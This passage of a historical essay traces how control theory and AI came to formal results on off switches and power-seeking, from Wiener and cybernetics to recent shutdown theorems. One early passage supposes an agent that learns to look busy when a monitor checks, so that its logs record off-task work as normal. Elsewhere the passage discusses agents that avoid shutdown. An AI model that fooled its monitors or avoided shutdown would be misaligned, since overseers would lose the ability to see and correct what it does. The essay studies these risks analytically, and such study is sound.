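The main objection to all this work is that nobody has an adequate state-space model of a language-model agent. Such a model would need variables that summarize everything relevant about the agent's past, and a rule for how they change. An agent's state includes billions of weights, the text it has read, its stored notes and the condition of every tool it uses. A small change in this state can have a large effect, since a single sentence on a web page may completely change the agent's next action.

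Eslami and Yu's budget requires a limit on how fast the agent changes its parameters and goals, but it is unclear what that limit would be if an agent can rewrite its instructions in one step. They accept that such bounds may be hard to verify for language models, and they set errors in interpreting language to zero.

Perrier replies that engineers developed stochastic and robust control for plants they cannot describe exactly. An approximate model may still yield useful bounds, and some practical controllers plan only a short way ahead and recalculate as they go. This is a good answer to the claim that complexity alone rules out control theory, but a weaker one to the lack of a model, because a robust controller still needs a stated set of possible plants. Perrier lists "tractable but faithful formal models of AI agent dynamics" first among topics for future research, conceding that these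 models are still missing.

A very coarse model can predict how often an agent will be off task. Suppose an engineer finds from the agent's logs that it goes off task in 1% of the steps it begins on task, and that monitoring brings it back in 20% of the steps it begins off task. In the long run, it will be off task about 5% of the time. The engineer can calculate this figure, and how far it would fall with better monitoring, without knowing anything about the agent's neural network.

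The calculation holds only while the two rates stay the same. If the agent learns to look busy when the monitor checks, and monitoring then brings it back in only 2% of off-task steps, it is off task a third of the time. The engineer might also miss the change in the logs, which would record many off-task steps as normal work. To predict the change, the engineer would need a model of how the agent responds to monitoring.

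## Why the formal account came late

In 1960, Wiener described a machine that wins a war game in a way that destroys the country. The first proofs about agents and their off switches appeared 55 years later.

| Case | Who set the goal | What was inside the loop | What counted as danger | What people proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine governor | The builder | Governor, valve and engine | Swings in speed that grow | When small disturbances die out |
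| Gun predictor and homeostat | The designers | Gunner and pilot as components; the homeostat's own wiring | A missed aircraft; a needle past its limit | The best forecast for a squared-error cost; how many responses a regulator needs |
| Samuel's checkers program | Samuel, through the fixed term for pieces | The scoring formula and the search | For Samuel, bad play; for Wiener, a wrong purpose that people notice too late | Nothing about purposes |
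| Optimal and adaptive controllers | The designer, through a cost function | Aircraft, controller and the controller's gain | A plant that differs from its model | An optimal controller may have almost no safety margin |
| Adaptive cruise control | The driver (speed) and the designer (distance) | The car and its gap to the next one | Leaving the safe set | The car stays in the safe set if the model is right |
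| Mars Polar Lander | The mission's engineers and managers | Software, sensors, engineers and managers | A safety constraint that no longer holds | Failure rates from fault trees; nothing about wrong goals |
| Off switch and power-seeking | A person, or nobody in particular | The agent, its switch and the person beside it | An agent that avoids shutdown | When a robot defers; that most reward functions favour keeping options open |
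| Agents that change their goals | The designer at first, then the agent | Memory, tools, controller and goal | Changing too fast; people losing the power to set goals | Stability if switches are slow enough |

In the first six cases, people outside the machine set its goal, and the theorems are mostly about whether the machine can reach it. Wiener and the safety engineers worried about machines that reach the wrong goal, but they proved nothing about them. The seventh case is the only one with a proof that derives the danger from the goal itself.

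Historians have documented some events that may explain the gap, such as the split between AI and cybernetics. Linking any of these events to a missing theorem requires inference, because people rarely record why they didn't prove something.

### An objective from outside the theory

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the off-switch paper, offered one explanation in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He described a "standard model" in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, economists maximise utility and AI researchers maximise reward. Each field takes the objective as given, so its theory has no way to represent a mistake in the objective.

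If Russell is right, we would expect technical papers to take an objective as given and consider only how to meet it. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) does this. It divides control problems into two classes. In the first, the controller makes the plant follow a given path, as a governor holds a given speed. In the second, it maximises or minimises a score of the plant's behaviour. The paper has no class for problems in which the controller must find out what the objective is. This example is useful because Sutton and colleagues were AI researchers addressing the American Control Conference, and they evidently expected both fields to accept the division. However, it is only one short paper, and the fact that it doesn't discuss wrong objectives is weak evidence by itself.

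Economics fits less well. Also in 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employer who can measure only part of a job. Paying for the measured part draws effort away from the rest, so a stronger incentive can leave the employer worse off. Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide, and her pupils gain x(10 − x) if she spends x of them on test practice. If a bonus for test scores leads her to increase practice from five hours to eight, the scores rise but the pupils' gain falls from 25 to 16. The model is a mathematical version of the wrong-objective problem, with a person in place of the machine, and it comes from one of the fields on Russell's list.

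The power-seeking theorems also keep the standard model, since each agent in them maximises a fixed reward function. Designers of robust controllers in the 1980s had kept one cost function and compared many plants. Turner and colleagues instead kept one environment and compared many reward functions.

A narrower version of Russell's explanation therefore seems better. Proving a theorem of this kind didn't require engineers to doubt their objectives, but it did require them to treat the objective as a variable. An engineer with one aircraft to stabilise has no reason to ask what most cost functions would make the controller do. This is an inference from the form of the theorems, and no engineer of the period seems to have said it.

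### How AI left cybernetics

The separation of the two fields is the best documented of the possible causes. John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for the workshop he was planning at Dartmouth. McCarthy (1988), in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that one of his reasons was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics was misguided in concentrating on analog feedback, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

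This is strong evidence of a motive, but the file that holds McCarthy's draft is dated July 1988, 33 years after he chose the name. He also had other reasons, including wanting a bolder title than *Automata Studies*, the collection of papers he was editing with Claude Shannon.

Accounts differ on how complete the break was. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) dates it to the Dartmouth meeting and says the two groups had little to do with each other afterwards. *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kline, 2011) draws on unpublished archives and describes the relationships between the fields in the 1950s as complex. Nosrati and colleagues go further, calling AI and cybernetics "closely intertwined" in the 1960s. Their examples are the Stanford Cart, a vehicle first built to study how to drive a lunar rover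 from Earth, and a robotic arm that Marvin Minsky built in 1968.

Both machines did use feedback, but that is weak evidence of whether the researchers read each other's work. The evidence about institutions favours Umpleby. According to Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins*, AI's leaders spent the 1960s firmly separating their field from topics they had inherited from cybernetics. It quotes Allen Newell's later remark that "the continuous-system folks ended up in electrical-engineering departments", while the AI researchers ended up in computer science. Work on neural networks, which had belonged to cybernetics, was prominent into the early 1960s, but over the next two decades researchers cited it far less often than work on symbols and logic.

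Cybernetics meanwhile lost its standing. Stephan, reviewing Kline's book *The Cybernetics Moment*, reports that Wiener's *Cybernetics* had sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949 and that grant proposals mentioning the subject did well in the 1950s. After that, engineers kept using feedback theory but largely dropped the word "cybernetics". A second reviewer, Swann, in *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, attributes the decline partly to the field's association with science fiction and partly to its thin results. He repeats the British cyberneticist Grey Walter's complaint that "so rarely has a cybernetic theorem predicted a novel effect".

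The usual explanation for the decline of cybernetics is money. AI had a generous patron in ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, where the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider ran an office for computing research. McCarthy says that AI would have grown much more slowly if it had needed the approval of ordinary scientific committees. Cybernetics had the Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois, where Ashby had moved from England and Roger Conant took his degree. Then the Mansfield Amendment, a law meant to calm campuses during the Vietnam War, cut off government funds for research without a military purpose. *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch* adds that most American funders were unfamiliar with the laboratory's approach to cognition. According to Umpleby, other programmes closed when their founders retired.

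Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, doubts that money was the main cause of the decline and looks for the cause in the cybernetic idea of a machine. The dates give that doubt some support. Swann dates the decline to the late 1950s and 1960s, but Umpleby dates the laboratory's loss of funds to the early 1970s. The amendment can therefore explain how the laboratory ended, but not why cybernetics had already lost prestige. The government did not abandon cybernetics between those dates. According to *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the CIA created the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964 because it feared that the Soviet Union was ahead. Umpleby traces the society to a Washington lunch club with members from the CIA, IBM and the Atomic Energy Commission.

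This history does not show that the split between control theory and AI delayed a theorem. The two fields still discussed machine purposes with each other. Four years after the Dartmouth workshop, Wiener based his warning on Samuel's checkers program, and Samuel replied in the same journal. Each field also had most of what it needed to prove a theorem. Control theorists had Bellman's decision processes, and AI researchers had programs with explicit goals.

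McCarthy's wish to avoid Wiener is less significant than it looks, because he chose the name "artificial intelligence" five years before Wiener's article in *Science*. Wiener had issued public warnings before then, but the passages from 1948 and 1950 that Müller (2022) quotes in *The History of Digital Ethics* are about the machines' potential for good and evil, and about people who might use them to control others. McCarthy's stated objection was to analog feedback. The split probably did make students of AI less likely to encounter Wiener's argument, but this inference is hard to test.

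### Machines that could not reach their own switch

Perhaps the formal account came late because early programs had no dangerous behavior to model. The General Problem Solver had no description of its power switch, and the worst Samuel's checkers program could do was lose a game. If so, we would expect the theory to come after the machines, as Maxwell's theory of governors came after the governor.

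Progress in learning systems only loosely explains the timing. The proofs began in 2015, when those systems were improving quickly, but the proofs were about hypothetical robots. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that disables its off switch, though nobody had built one, so the lack of such a robot was no obstacle in 1960 either.

The most prominent researchers before 2015 expected to see such machines in their lifetimes, so a change in expectations does not explain why the formal account came late. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965, as Müller records, that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. At almost the same time, Good was writing about ultraintelligent machines.

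Small models would also have been enough for Wiener's own example. Suppose every strategy in the war game has two scores, its points in the game and its value to the country, both measured in standard deviations from the average strategy. Let both scores follow a bell curve, with a correlation of −0.2 between them. The strategy with the most points then has an expected value to the country of

−0.2 × (its expected points).

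| Strategies the machine compares | Expected points of the best one | Expected value to the country |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −0.65 |

The machine that searches harder does more damage, although its scoring rule stays the same. In 1925 the statistician Leonard Tippett published tables from which one can work out the middle column, so Wiener could have done this calculation in an afternoon. He would also have seen that with a correlation of +0.2, every sign in the last column changes and the harder search helps the country. The model therefore justifies a warning only if one already has a reason to expect a negative correlation.

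We can only guess why Wiener didn't write such a model down. He was addressing scientists in general and wanted them to be careful, and he may have thought that a theorem would add little. It is easier to explain why nobody pressed him for one, because machines were still weak. A funder in 1960 could see a use for a theory of unstable aircraft, but not for a theory of checkers programs that acted against their designers' intentions.

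### The missing tools

Bellman published the Markov decision process in 1957, but AI researchers and control engineers didn't share a method for learning to act in one until three decades later. Sutton and colleagues explain that until then, nearly all adaptive optimal controllers worked *indirectly*. At each step the controller updated its estimate of how the plant behaves and then recalculated the best actions from that estimate, which takes a lot of computation.

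Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is *direct* because it needs no model of the plant. The machine stores a number Q for each action in each state, its current estimate of all the reward to come. After every step it makes a correction:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q).

The number α sets the size of the correction, and γ discounts later rewards, as it does in POWER. Suppose an engine is running slowly and the stored value of opening the valve is 4. The machine opens the valve, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state whose best action is worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With α = 0.1, the machine raises the stored value a tenth of the way to that estimate, from 4 to 4.6.

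Sutton and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a combination of two older methods. The suggested value of 10 comes from Bellman's dynamic programming, and the small step towards it comes from *stochastic approximation*, a 1951 technique for finding an answer from noisy measurements. The two fields have since largely merged in this area, and Bertsekas's *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* treats its title and "reinforcement learning" as names for the same subject.

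Even the tool that arrived around 1990 had parts from the 1950s. Sutton pointed out in 1988 that Samuel's checkers program was the earliest to learn from the difference between successive estimates. According to Nosrati and colleagues, engineers were using the phrase "reinforcement learning" by 1965. They also describe Cybertron, a machine that Raytheon built in the early 1960s to learn to recognise sonar signals. But Bradtke noted in the early 1990s that there were still few proofs that such methods settle on the right answer, and that these covered only systems with finitely many states.

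Three later results make it possible to check how much the missing tools matter.

The work on safely interruptible agents relies on a proof of what Q-learning eventually learns, which Watkins and Peter Dayan published in 1992. The work could hardly have been done before then, but it took another 24 years to appear.

The power-seeking theorems concern the best policies and involve no learning. Their simplest case, in which two of three final states lie on one branch, can be proved by listing the six possible orderings of those states. A mathematician in 1960 could have followed the general versions, which use decision processes and an argument about swapping states.

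The off-switch game rests on Good's theorem about free information. He published his proof of it in 1967, about a year after his paper on the docile ultraintelligent machine. He therefore had the question and a large part of the answer at nearly the same time, but neither paper connects the two. This makes it harder to explain the delay by a lack of tools or by the division between fields.

The robot in the off-switch game has to infer a person's wishes, and the mathematics for this also existed decades before the game, when people were using it for other purposes. Missing tools are still a better explanation here than elsewhere, because Wiener's generation had modelled people in the loop only as components with delays. But in 1964 Kalman asked which costs a given controller minimises, and in 1965 Åström extended decision processes to states that the controller cannot observe, which can include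 a person's wishes. Andrew Ng and Russell took up the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour in 2000, and the off-switch paper followed in 2016.

### Philosophers and internet forums

The essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* claims that every generation since the 1940s has rediscovered Wiener's problem and proposed much the same remedies. It names rich businessmen and "esoteric internet subcultures" among the latest to do so. If concern about AI developed outside engineering, one would expect the early arguments to be in prose and the first proofs to come from people connected to those groups.

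The popular and formal work on these dangers came largely from the same circle of people. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the research institute where Soares worked and later started the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute, both co-wrote the 2015 paper on shutdown, and Armstrong later wrote about interruptible agents with Orseau.

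Computing also did little to pass on the habits of safety engineers. American electrical engineers adopted principles of professional conduct in 1912, but Müller observes that computer scientists usually do not see their field as a branch of engineering. He suggests that this may stem from an exemption from professional licensing that the electrical and telephone industries won. One can infer that a programmer of the 1970s could finish a degree without hearing of a fault tree or a stability margin.

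The explanation has two weaknesses. The off-switch paper came from a leading engineering faculty. And a forum that opened in 2009 cannot explain why nobody proved anything between 1960 and 2000, so this account explains at most the last part of the delay.

Outsiders to control theory may have hastened the formal account rather than delayed it. An engineer asks what one controller will do with one cost function. The claim that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself is about goals in general, which is how a philosopher would put it. Omohundro and Bostrom both argued for versions of this claim in words before Turner and colleagues tried to prove one. If engineers had no reason to generalize in this way, the theorems might have come later still without the outsiders. This is conjecture, but it fits the order of publication and the narrower version of Russell's explanation.

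The outsiders probably did lose readers among engineers because of their style. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* criticizes them for imagining an opponent so clever and hard to understand that, on their own assumptions, nothing could stop it. The designers of robust controllers knew that an engineer cannot design against an opponent with no stated limits.

### Whether it was late at all

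A control theorist could argue that the formal account already existed in scattered pieces. In 1956 Ashby's law set a limit on what any regulator can do, and in 1960 Kalman defined which states a controller can reach. From 1972, risk-sensitive control gave extra weight to rare disasters. Constrained decision processes scored the goal and the constraints separately, and reachability analysis identified the states from which failure is unavoidable. On this view, researchers in the 2010s combined existing ideas.

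There are good reasons to hold this view. The off-switch result is close to a corollary of Good's theorem, and controllability is closely related to POWER. *On AI vs/as cybernetics* quotes Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, making a similar point about AI as a whole. He says that Wiener's programme of statistics, control and information theory has come to dominate the field under McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence".

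But in every one of these older theories, the designer has to specify the danger in advance. Suppose a designer in 2005 had listed "the operator can no longer stop the machine" as a failure. Reachability analysis would have found the states from which that failure is certain. It would not have revealed that a machine built to play chess has a reason to enter those states, because the calculation does not include the machine's objective. Including it takes one more step, asking what the best policy for that objective does when the machine reaches its off switch. A researcher could have answered that with Bellman's method in 1957. The existing theories left only this short step, which makes it harder to believe that its difficulty delayed the formal account.

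Whether the formal account came late also depends on the comparison. Maxwell explained why governors hunt about eighty years after Watt fitted one to a steam engine, when thousands of engines already had the problem. Doyle's counterexample came eleven years after a controller shook X-15-3 apart. By comparison, the theorems about off switches were early, because they appeared before anyone had a machine that could plan to disable one. They were late compared with Wiener's warning, and later still compared with the mathematics they use.
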